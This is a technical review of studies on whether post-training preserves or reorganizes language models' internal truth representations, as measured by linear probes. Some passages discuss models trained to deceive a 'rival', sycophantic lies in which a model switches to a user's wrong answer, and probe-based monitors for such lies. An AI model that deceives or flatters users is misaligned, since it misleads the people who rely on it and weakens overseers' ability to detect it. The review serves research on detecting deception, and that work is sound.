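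Reading several tokens reduces this risk but requires more labels. With 100 labels on Qwen2.5-7B, a probe that learned to weight the last 64 positions had an error 0.057 higher than that of a last-token probe. With 10,000 labels, its error was 0.040 lower.

A probe that reads the token just before an answer can also learn to predict that answer instead of the truth, because the two always match if the model answers honestly on every training statement. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that learn to deceive a "rival" but not an "ally", using a probe trained on the ally's prompts and tested on the rival's. As the models' training went on, the probe's AUROC at the final layer fell below 0.5, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. At layer 13, the probe's accuracy hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at the final layer could conclude that training had removed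 or reversed the model's representation of truth.

### Layer

In Wu and Wei's tests of Qwen2.5 base models, the best layer for a truth probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network at all seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, using the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 for the smallest model and 0.018 for the largest, both above the 0.015 yardstick. If post-training moved the best layer, the accuracy of a probe fixed at one layer would change even if accuracy at the best layer stayed the same.

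A probe can score highly at a layer without having found truth there. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32 onward. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 got nearly everything backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. This would happen if they had learned whether the city and country belong together, since adding "not" reverses a statement's truth without changing that association. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds of statement correctly.

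The changeover happens around layer 12 in that model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose layers by comparing the distance between true and false statements with the spread within each group, which gave layer 12 for the base Llama 3.1 8B and layer 13 for the instruct version. If the base model changes over at a similar depth, a one-layer difference there could affect how well a probe handles negation.

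The best layer also depends on the task. Probes could read truth in early layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic. Plotting each checkpoint's score at every layer is therefore better than comparing a single score from each. If one number is necessary, researchers should choose each checkpoint's layer using separate validation statements.

Choosing a probe's layer by its accuracy on the test statements inflates the reported accuracy. With 200 statements and a probe at chance, each layer's accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and the best of 32 independent layers would average about 57%. Neighboring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their older plots because of this inflation.

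### Probe type and shuffled labels

Most truth probes use logistic regression. A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between true and false statements. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Some researchers use a small neural network, which can learn a curved boundary.

These probe types usually perform similarly. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found logistic regression and the SVM most accurate, with the neural network somewhat less so. Bao and colleagues found that probe type mattered noticeably in the two Llama-2-7B models and the base Llama-2-13B, but hardly at all in more capable models. Probe type could therefore affect a stage comparison if the earlier checkpoint is weak and the later one is strong.

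How much of the network the probe reads matters more. Wu and Wei also tested a larger probe that reads every layer and token. For Qwen2.5-72B with 32 labels, the simpler last-token probe's AUROC was up to 0.28 higher. With a million labels, the larger probe's AUROC was higher by 0.08 on the smallest model and by less than 0.005 on the two largest. They tested post-trained checkpoints only with the last-token probe, so it isn't known whether the larger probe would show the same improvement.

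A shuffled-label check tests whether the procedure inflates a probe's held-out accuracy. The researcher randomly shuffles the training labels, retrains the probe and tests it on the held-out statements. Average accuracy over several shuffles should be close to 50%. A clearly higher average suggests an error in the procedure, such as using the test set to choose the layer.

This check doesn't detect word cues, because shuffling also breaks the link between the words and the labels. Ruling out word cues requires a text-only classifier.

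Few published studies in this area include this kind of check. Wu and Wei describe a related test, which assigns a random label to each word, but they didn't run it. Bao and colleagues kept the true labels and replaced Llama 3.1 8B's weights with random ones. On statements about animals, four types of probe then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. This suggests that pretraining produced the structure the probes found. The random-weights test doesn't check for mistakes that could affect one checkpoint more than another, so a stage comparison should include a shuffled-label test for every checkpoint.

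### The number of labels

Wu and Wei tested the Olmo 3 base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and the final stage, all in the same template. Their results show how much the label budget affects the difference between stages.

| Probe error | 7B, 1,000 labels | 7B, 1 million labels | 32B, 1,000 labels | 32B, 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.21 | 0.111 | 0.15 | 0.072 |
| Post-trained | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.096 | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.062 |
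| Reduction | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.015 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ranges cover the three post-trained checkpoints, and the single figures are for the final one. With 1,000 labels, the improvement is three to five times as large as with a million. It is also a larger share of the base model's error, roughly a quarter to a third compared with about a seventh.

The label budget can also change which stage appears to produce the gain. With a million labels, the three post-trained checkpoints are within 0.002 of each other, so the whole gain is present after SFT. With 1,000 labels, DPO seems to lower the 7B model's error further, from 0.16 to 0.14, but not the 32B model's.

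A formula that Wu and Wei fitted to their results helps explain this. For a model with *N* billion parameters and a last-token probe with *D* labels, the error is approximately

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{B^g}{B^g + (D\sqrt{N})^g}$$

*E*(*N*) is the floor, the error that remains with plenty of labels. The fraction is the share of the gap between chance error and the floor that remains. A smaller *B* means the probe needs fewer labels, and *g* controls how gradually the error falls.

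Wu and Wei fitted this formula to the seven sizes of Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. *B* was 281 for the base models and 16 for the instruct models, and *g* was 0.65 and 0.53 respectively. For the 7B size, these values imply that a probe trained with 1,000 labels still has 18% of the distance to its error floor left to cover on the base model and 6% on the instruct model. With 100,000 labels, the figures are about 1% and 0.6%. If both models had the same floor of 0.10, the probe's error with 1,000 labels would still be about 0.05 lower on the instruct model.

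A difference found with few labels can therefore mean that truth has become easier to find, even if the activations contain little more information about it. For example, post-training might make the difference between true and false statements a larger part of the activations. That matters for building a monitor from a few hundred examples, but the result with many labels is more relevant to a claim about what the model represents.

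Qwen2.5's floor probably fell as well. With 100,000 labels, the most Wu and Wei used for these instruct models, the error after post-training was 0.60 to 0.87 times the base model's, depending on size. The evidence from newer models is less clear. Two post-trained 27B models, one from Qwen3.5 and one from Qwen3.6, had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 predicted for a Qwen3.5 base model of that size. However, the prediction extends a line fitted to much smaller models, and for some of those models the line is off by more than the gap seen here.

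Many studies can't use a million labels. Poulis and colleagues trained on 700 to 1,400 statements per task, a typical number. A study of that size can still report the error at several label counts, such as 100, 300 and 1,000. If the difference between stages shrinks as the number of labels grows, the difference measured at the largest count probably overestimates the difference between the floors.

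### The test set and ceiling effects

If a base model's probe is already close to perfect, later checkpoints can't do much better, so the comparison can detect harm from post-training but not improvement. This ceiling effect is common with simple facts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 in every domain when trained and tested on statements from the same domain.

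Small test sets make this worse. Poulis and colleagues' set of city statements has 478 test items, so accuracies of 99.0% and 99.6% would differ by only three statements. Reporting error instead of accuracy helps readers notice that a drop from 2% to 1% halves the error, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

Researchers can avoid the ceiling by testing probes on unfamiliar kinds of statements. In Wu and Wei's task, the training and test statements cover different relations, such as birthplaces and military service, so a probe can't succeed by learning patterns particular to one relation. This also reduces the influence of word cues. Garg found that a text-only classifier trained on the two sets of number comparisons was at chance on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes were 97% accurate. Poulis and colleagues cite *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, which changed the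 input statements, as further evidence that truth probes are more fragile than researchers had assumed.

The choice of unfamiliar statements used to test a probe can determine the result. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes transfer better between ordinary truths and sycophantic lies in base models than in chat models, so post-training appears to harm transfer on that test. A stage comparison should include more than one kind of test statement and report the results for each kind separately.

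Probe scores on harder statements can also depend on something other than how the model represents truth. One of Poulis and colleagues' tasks is to judge whether a list contains a stated number of cities from a country. Probes were almost perfect with two cities, but AUROC fell to about 0.8 with three or more, probably because the model has to count. If post-training improved a model's counting, the probe's score on this task could rise without any change in how the model represents truth.

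### Stage or ability

Differences in ability can confound a comparison between stages even on simple statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5, a lenient standard.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer, base | Topics with successful transfer, tuned |
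|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. In their results, differences between models are much larger than differences between stages, and at the largest size the stages differ by one topic. They placed the base and tuned models on a single scale of ability, so their results can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of training stage. If a tuned model handles negation better than its base, the simplest explanation may be that it understands negation better.

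In Wu and Wei's data, each doubling in size among the Olmo 3 base models multiplies the probe error by about 0.82, so the reduction from post-training with a million labels is equivalent to making the base model about 65% larger. Midtraining and the other late parts of pretraining have a bigger effect, reducing the 7B model's error from 0.151 at the end of the main pretraining stage to 0.111 in the released base model. Treating the earlier checkpoint as the base would make the reduction from post-training appear to be 0.055 instead of 0.015.

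To check for this confound, a researcher can ask each checkpoint directly whether the same statements are true. If the answers improve from one checkpoint to the next by about as much as the probe does, the probe's gain may reflect only the model's greater ability. A researcher can also limit the test to facts that the base model already gets right on a separate set of questions.

### Refitted and transferred probes

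To compare two checkpoints, a researcher can train a new probe on each one, or train a probe on the first and apply it unchanged to the second. Training new probes tests whether truth is linearly readable at each stage, while reusing the first probe tests whether it is still readable along the same direction. If the model's further training rotated its activations without losing information, a new probe would be as accurate as before, but the reused probe might do no better than guessing.

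Ravulapalli and Chadha compared transferred and refitted probes during reinforcement learning on code, using the Olmo 3 line that starts directly from the base model. Their probes identified which word was paired with a given name in the prompt, rather than whether a statement was true. Over the run, the accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. A study that used only the transferred probe would have reported about twice the loss. They warn that the difference between these losses isn't an exact measure of the effect of rotation, because both probes are imperfect.

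A transferred probe can also fail simply because further training shifts all its scores by the same amount. Suppose it gives true statements a score of 2 and false ones a score of −2, with the cutoff at 0. If further training adds 3 to every score, they become 5 and 1, and the probe labels everything true. Its accuracy falls to 50%, but its AUROC is still 1. Subtracting each checkpoint's average activation before applying the probe removes the shift without using any labels from the new checkpoint.

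*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that truth probes trained on base models lose little accuracy when applied to tuned models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) extends the question to distilled models. Both results are easier to interpret when the transferred probe is compared with one refitted on the later model using the same layer, token and number of labels.

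Comparing the two probes' weights directly needs a further control, because two probes trained on different samples of statements from the same checkpoint can also point in fairly different directions, especially when there are fewer statements than weights. Low similarity between stages is evidence of a change only if it is clearly lower than the similarity between two such probes within one stage.

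## Whether post-training changes the representation of truth or its use in answers

Suppose a base model answers 60% of true-or-false questions correctly and its tuned version answers 90%. Post-training may have added information about truth to the model's activations, or it may have taught the model to use information that was already there. Either change could explain the improvement, but a truth probe can help tell them apart because it predicts truth from the activations, whether or not the model uses that information to answer. If a probe is 95% accurate on both checkpoints, the second explanation is more likely.

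Post-training can also make truth easier for a probe to find without changing any answers. Changes in answers and in probe accuracy are therefore separate findings, and researchers need to measure both on the same statements to relate them.

### Putting answers and probes on the same scale

A probe gives each statement a graded score, so comparing it with a model's one-word verdicts is unfair. The answer can be graded too:

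$$v = \log P(\text{True}) - \log P(\text{False})$$

Suppose *v* is −1 for every true statement and −3 for every false one. The model then answers "False" every time and gets half of the statements right, but the AUROC of *v* is 1. The errors come only from a bias toward "False", and the answer probabilities still separate true statements from false ones. A probe with 100% accuracy might therefore seem to have found knowledge that the model fails to express, even though the answer probabilities contain it too.

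Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether a model's activations contain information missing from its output. On a task with 25 possible answers, they trained one classifier on Pythia-1.4B's final activations and another on the scores the model gave to the candidate answers. On questions that the fully pretrained model got wrong, the activation classifier was right 14% of the time and the score classifier 18%, and their log losses were nearly equal. Both classifiers were weak and had only 20 training examples per answer, so the activations may still contain information that the scores lack. But the result shows why a probe that beats a model's top answer isn't enough to establish hidden knowledge.

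Laubrock separates the two components with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgments. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well *v* separates the two classes:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUROC})$$

Here *z* converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a *d*′ of 0, and 0.76 gives 1. A negative *d*′ means the model ranks the classes in the wrong order, which a bias toward one answer can't cause. A separate measure, the criterion, captures that bias.

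The separation held approximately in practice. In a test of whether models could recognize AI-written texts, Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Changing the stated percentage moved the criterion by 1.19 on average, while *d*′ changed by 0.14 in no consistent direction.

### A truth probe that transfers from base to tuned models

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* provides the main evidence that post-training preserves the direction a truth probe uses. The study compares Llama-3.1-8B with two models that were post-trained from it separately, Meta's instruct version and the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3.

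The researchers used mass-mean probes at layer 12. For each of six sets of statements, they trained a probe on the other five and tested it on that set. They also applied the base model's probe, unchanged, to the activations of the tuned models. The figures are percentages of statements classified correctly, and the last row is calculated from the others.

| Test set | Base probe on base | SFT probe on SFT | Base probe on SFT | Instruct probe on instruct | Base probe on instruct |
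|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Mean | 89.5 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 93.2 |

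The base probe does about as well on the tuned models as their own probes do. The difference is never more than four points, and on average the base probe is slightly ahead. If post-training had rotated the truth direction much, the base probe should have done worse.

But the activations did change. On the cities set, the base probe gets 81% right on the base model and 96% on the instruct model. Its weights are identical in the two tests, so the probe's direction can't explain the difference. Post-training may have moved true and false statements further apart along that direction, or shifted all of them to a better position relative to the probe's cutoff. The study reports accuracy but not AUROC, so we can't tell which. The cities set accounts for two-thirds of the base probe's average gain between the two models, and the probe did slightly worse on two of the six sets.

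According to the main text, the researchers computed the truth direction with four solved examples in the prompt, but according to an appendix, they used bare statements and read the last token. The difference matters because Poulis and colleagues found that a cue to answer can make the direction nearly perpendicular to the one for a bare statement. If the appendix is right, the result describes how the model represents a statement it has just read, before anyone has asked about it.

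The researchers also tested whether the truth direction affects answers. They added it to the activations at layers 8 to 12 and measured the effect as the fraction of the distance that P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) moved toward the opposite extreme. For a false statement, where that extreme is 1, an effect of 0.9 moves a difference of −0.8 to 0.82. On the cities set, the instruct model's own direction had an effect of 0.88 and the base model's had 0.90. Across all six sets and both tuned models, the effects of the two directions differed by no more than 0.04. The tuned models therefore respond to the base model's direction, but this doesn't show that they rely on it in normal use.

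Mistral-7B and its instruct version gave similar results. The researchers also tried an SFT version of Mistral but left it out because it performed no better than guessing on these statements. Including it would have been a good test of whether the truth direction survives SFT even when the model can no longer classify the statements accurately.

### The refusal direction does change

The same study examined refusal, which provides a check that its methods can detect a change. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The base model's refusal direction has very low cosine similarity with those of the tuned models.

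| Change made to the instruct model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own direction removed (harmful) or added (harmless) | 1% | 100% |
| The SFT model's direction removed or added | 36% | 98% |
| The base model's direction removed or added | 95% | 8% |

Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction nearly eliminates refusals of harmful requests, but removing the base model's direction has little effect. Adding the base direction to the SFT model, however, raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%.

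It is less clear that post-training rotated an existing refusal direction. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction reduced this only to 17%. Its truth direction already worked well, but it may never have had a well-developed refusal direction, in which case post-training created one.

### Negated statements: near-perfect probes and repaired answers

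Laubrock measured both probes and answers in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and in their post-trained versions. The most informative truth test used 748 pairs of negated statements, each containing a true statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and a false one. The models classified each statement as true or false, and Laubrock averaged *v* over both orders of the answer options.

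Laubrock labels comparisons "clean" when the models receive the same plain-text prompt, and confounded when each model receives its native format. The statistical tests also exclude any condition in which the model put less than 30% of its probability on the two answer words. This threshold is lenient, since a model can pass it while usually writing something else.

Laubrock trained a new probe on each checkpoint and read the activations at the last token of the prompt. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.998, before and after post-training. The results for the answers were very different. The AUROCs below are calculated from the published values of *d*′.

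| Model | Base answers | After SFT | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.52 (low answer mass) | not released | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 (low answer mass) | not released | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | not released | 1.00 |

In Apertus, the base model's answers ranked false statements above true ones, although a probe could separate them perfectly. SFT fully corrected this. It also produced all of the improvement in OLMo 2, where the later stages lowered *d*′ slightly, from 3.36 to 3.10. Both Gemma models improved too, but their base models fall below the 30% threshold, so their starting values are unreliable. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models had no deficit to correct.

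The fall in *d*′ for OLMo 3's answers, from 4.54 to 3.80, isn't good evidence of harm, because *d*′ stretches differences near the ceiling. In AUROC, the fall is from over 0.999 to 0.996.

It would be easy to conclude that SFT changed only the use of truth and left its representation alone. But a probe that is already near-perfect can't improve, and a newly trained probe can hide a change of direction. Laubrock also trained a probe on ordinary statements about cities and applied it to the negated ones within the same checkpoint:

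| Model | AUROC on negated statements, base | AUROC on negated statements, after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 |

In the base models, this probe gets most negated statements backwards, as it would if it had learned whether a city and country belong together. After SFT, the same procedure finds a direction that classifies negated statements correctly, at least in Apertus. So the base models' activations already encoded whether negated statements were true, but how this encoding relates to the one for ordinary statements changed after SFT.

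For statements about more varied facts, post-training changed the answers much less. In OLMo 2, for example, the base model's answers already had a *d*′ of 1.79, compared with 2.15 for the probe, so there was little decodable information left for post-training to bring into the answers.

### Authorship judgments: answers that got worse

The other main test asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. It shows that post-training can also make answers reflect less of what a probe can find, though the test doesn't concern the truth of statements. Probes separated human from AI texts well, with median *d*′ values of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better, so the probes may have relied on ordinary differences in style.

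When base and final models were given the same prompt, *d*′ for the answers fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11), roughly equivalent to a drop in AUROC from 0.52 to 0.43, or from near chance to slightly below chance. Averaging the confounded comparisons the same way gives a change of −0.44, which would overstate the effect of training by about 30%.

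One-word verdicts would have shown little of this, because in 23 of the 36 plain-prompt conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

The average effect is fairly robust, but individual comparisons are less consistent. When two other versions of the prompt were included, the average change was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall under all three prompts. Requiring at least half of the probability to be on the two answer words gave a similar average, −0.31, but its interval just included zero.

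Most of the change happened at SFT. On the textbook summaries, these were the values of *d*′ for the two models with the clearest change:

| Model | Base | After SFT | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.46, −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.00, −0.03, −0.04 |

OLMo 3 Instruct was one exception. On the chat messages, it got worse only at the preference stage, from −0.09 after SFT to −0.30 after DPO.

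Showing the models 16 correctly labeled texts raised *d*′ in most cases, so a mistaken idea of what AI text looks like may explain part of the poor performance. Even with these examples, the post-trained models remained less sensitive than their bases in all five comparisons.

### Where in the network the change occurs

Laubrock used activation patching to find which part of the computation had changed. This method runs one checkpoint but replaces its activations at chosen tokens in one layer with those of another checkpoint. If inserting the SFT model's activations into the base model corrects its answers, those activations account for the difference between the two models' answers.

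For negated statements, the repair had reached the tokens after the statement (the instruction to answer and the word "Answer:") by about the middle of the network in all four models tested. So far, this fits the view that post-training changes how a model uses the statement.

The effect of exchanging lower-layer activations differed between models. In OLMo 2, inserting the SFT model's activations for the statement itself at layer 12 raised the base model's AUROC from about 0.60 to 0.97, close to the SFT model's 0.99. The base model's upper layers could therefore use the SFT model's activations correctly. On the *d*′ scale, the exchange transferred 82% of the difference between the checkpoints. The same kind of exchange transferred at most 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B.

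OLMo 2 gave a similar result when the statement came before the question, so the task can't have influenced how the model represented the statement. SFT seems to have changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, even though a probe at the last token scored nearly 100% throughout.

For authorship, the answer depends on which tokens are probed. On the tokens of the text, transferring probes between base and final models lowered *d*′ by an average of no more than 0.15 at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. Researchers using the same models and texts could therefore disagree about whether post-training preserves the representation or reorganizes it.

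Newly trained probes also performed worse at the last token after post-training in four of the six families on at least one set of texts. In Gemma 3 4B, *d*′ fell by 0.90 on the textbook summaries. Post-training may therefore have made some information harder to extract at that position, as well as changing its direction.

Patching may find a difference at the tokens after a statement, but this doesn't show that the difference began there, because those tokens have already collected information from the statement in lower layers. For authorship, patching across layers covered only OLMo 2 and Apertus.

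### Training data can change the answers while probes stay the same

The training data may explain why post-training improved judgments of truth but harmed judgments of authorship. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data by keyword and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. However, a keyword search can't show which examples mattered.

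A training experiment provides more direct evidence. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 added judgments of who had written German news texts. These judgments had correct labels in some versions and random labels in others. The table gives *d*′ for the answers, averaged over three runs.

| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
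|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news sources | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and textbooks but made them worse than chance on chats. The activations still contained the information about the chats, since a probe trained on the chat activations had a *d*′ of 1.32 after fine-tuning, compared with 1.42 in the base model. The answers had begun to follow features that distinguish AI news from human news, some of which indicate the opposite in chats. A news probe from the base model also got the chats backwards, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned models' answers to individual chats.

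This is good evidence that training data can change which information a model uses. It doesn't explain the harm from OLMo 2's official SFT, because the version without added judgments didn't reproduce it. On the textbook summaries, that version had the same *d*′ as the base model (−0.12), while the official checkpoint had a *d*′ of −0.50. The experiment used only about 2% of the original conversations and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

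### Sycophantic lies

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of ordinary falsehoods, which seems to conflict with the finding that post-training preserves the truth direction.

To build the sycophancy set, the researchers asked a model multiple-choice science questions. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert user and the answer that user gave. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. In the matching honest case, the user endorsed the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell lies from honest replies just by detecting agreement.

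Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had these AUROCs when applied to the sycophantic replies:

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

A third, smaller Llama pair changed in the same direction. Probes could still detect sycophantic lies in the chat models. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on sycophantic replies scored above 0.95 on held-out ones, and a single probe trained on all kinds of lies worked well on every kind. The drop therefore reflects a change in how closely sycophantic lies resemble other falsehoods.

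Some of the drop could come from the prompt format. The researchers presented the ordinary statements as an assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact", and the sycophantic answers also came in an assistant's turn. They don't state whether the base models read plain "User" and "Assistant" labels or the chat template's special tokens. The two-by-two design described earlier would show whether the format contributed to the drop.

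The test questions may also differ between checkpoints. The researchers drew the lies from a model's own answers, and if they did this separately for each checkpoint, the base and chat models were tested on different questions. Llama 70B switched its answer on 8.5% of questions, more often when its confidence in the original answer was lower. A probe might score differently on two checkpoints because one switched low-confidence answers and the other switched high-confidence ones. The researchers kept only confident or correct original answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't give the checkpoints the same questions.

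The result also depends on the probe's regularization, a penalty that keeps its weights small. For the two Qwen2.5 pairs, the difference between the base and chat models appeared only with stronger regularization. A claim about how post-training changes the model's geometry should ideally hold for any reasonable choice of penalty.

The paper's most useful tool for stage comparisons is a better measure of similarity between two probes. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension of the activations equal weight, including dimensions along which they barely vary. The researchers weight the dimensions by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

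$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B)=\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

A low ordinary cosine similarity between truth probes from two training stages is weak evidence that the truth direction has changed, because it ignores how much the activations vary in each dimension. For example, if two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), their ordinary cosine is −0.98. But if the activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, the cosine weighted by variance is 0.98, because the second dimension hardly affects either probe's scores. Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

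### Two other studies across training stages

Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo 2 7B through every training stage on a simpler test. Each prompt listed several names with a task for each, followed by distracting text and a question about one name's task. The model failed on 194 of 400 trials as a base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. Probe accuracy for the correct task rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then leveled off. Because the answers and the probe improved at the same stage, better use of unchanged information doesn't fully explain the improvement in answers. The test measures memory for the prompt rather than truth, and the released code doesn't yet include everything needed to reproduce these figures.

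AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, found a clearer case of post-training changing how a model uses a representation. They asked OLMo 2 32B to fact-check claims from social-media posts and varied only the poster's job. At every training stage, a probe could distinguish lower-status from higher-status jobs with nearly 100% accuracy. In the base model, a lower-status job made the answer "false" slightly less likely. After SFT it made "false" slightly more likely, and it still did after DPO and in the final model.

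A ceiling also limits this probe, so AlDahoul and Zaki measured the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of job as well, and found that it didn't grow with training. Adding the job direction to the activations moved the base model's answers toward "true" and the final model's toward "false", by about as much as changing the job itself did. They predicted this pattern before testing it on 400 new claims. Answer mass was at least 0.97 for every checkpoint in their comparison of model families, so it is not a concern.

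The effect is real but smaller than one percentage point. It seems to depend on the training recipe, since it appeared in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 70B, which share much of their post-training data, but not in the model Meta post-trained from the same Llama base as Tülu 3 70B.

Even here, representation and use are hard to separate fully. In the base model, the job direction pointed partly away from the direction for false claims, with a cosine of −0.24. That relationship disappeared after SFT, although the model still represented the job about as strongly as before.

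### Preserved or reorganized?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the statements, the prompt and the kind of transfer that researchers tested.

| Study | Statements | Prompt | Transfer tested | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* | Simple facts | Bare statement, according to the appendix | Base probe to tuned model | Little or no loss |
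| Laubrock | Negated facts | Same plain question for both | Ordinary to negated statements, within each model | Large improvement in two models |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Sycophantic replies | User and assistant turns, base format not stated | Ordinary statements to sycophantic replies, within each model | Worse in Llama, mixed in Qwen |

The first and third results can both be correct, because post-training could move the direction for sycophantic lies without moving the direction for ordinary truth. For example, the angle between the two directions might be 45 degrees in the base model and 80 degrees in the chat model. A probe trained on ordinary facts in the base model would then transfer perfectly to the chat model, but it would detect the chat model's sycophantic lies less well than the base model's.

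Neither paper trained a sycophancy probe on the base model and applied it to the chat model using the same questions, replies and format. If that probe failed while a base-model probe for ordinary facts still worked, post-training would have moved the sycophancy direction in particular. If both probes worked, the drop in transfer would more likely come from the different test items or the template.

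If "truth directions are preserved" means that post-training does not change the representation of any kind of statement, the patching results for OLMo 2 and the improved transfer from ordinary to negated statements both count against it. Neither result contradicts the narrower finding about the six sets in the first table, none of which is a set of negated statements.

The evidence that post-training keeps the truth direction is fairly strong for short, affirmative facts in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Wu and Wei found lower probe errors after post-training, but this doesn't contradict that evidence, because they trained a new probe on each checkpoint and didn't test whether the direction had moved. Post-training can make the representation of truth more consistent for negation in at least some models. It is plausible that post-training also separates sycophantic lies from other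 falsehoods, but this is less certain because the template, the test questions and the probe's regularization could each account for part of the difference.
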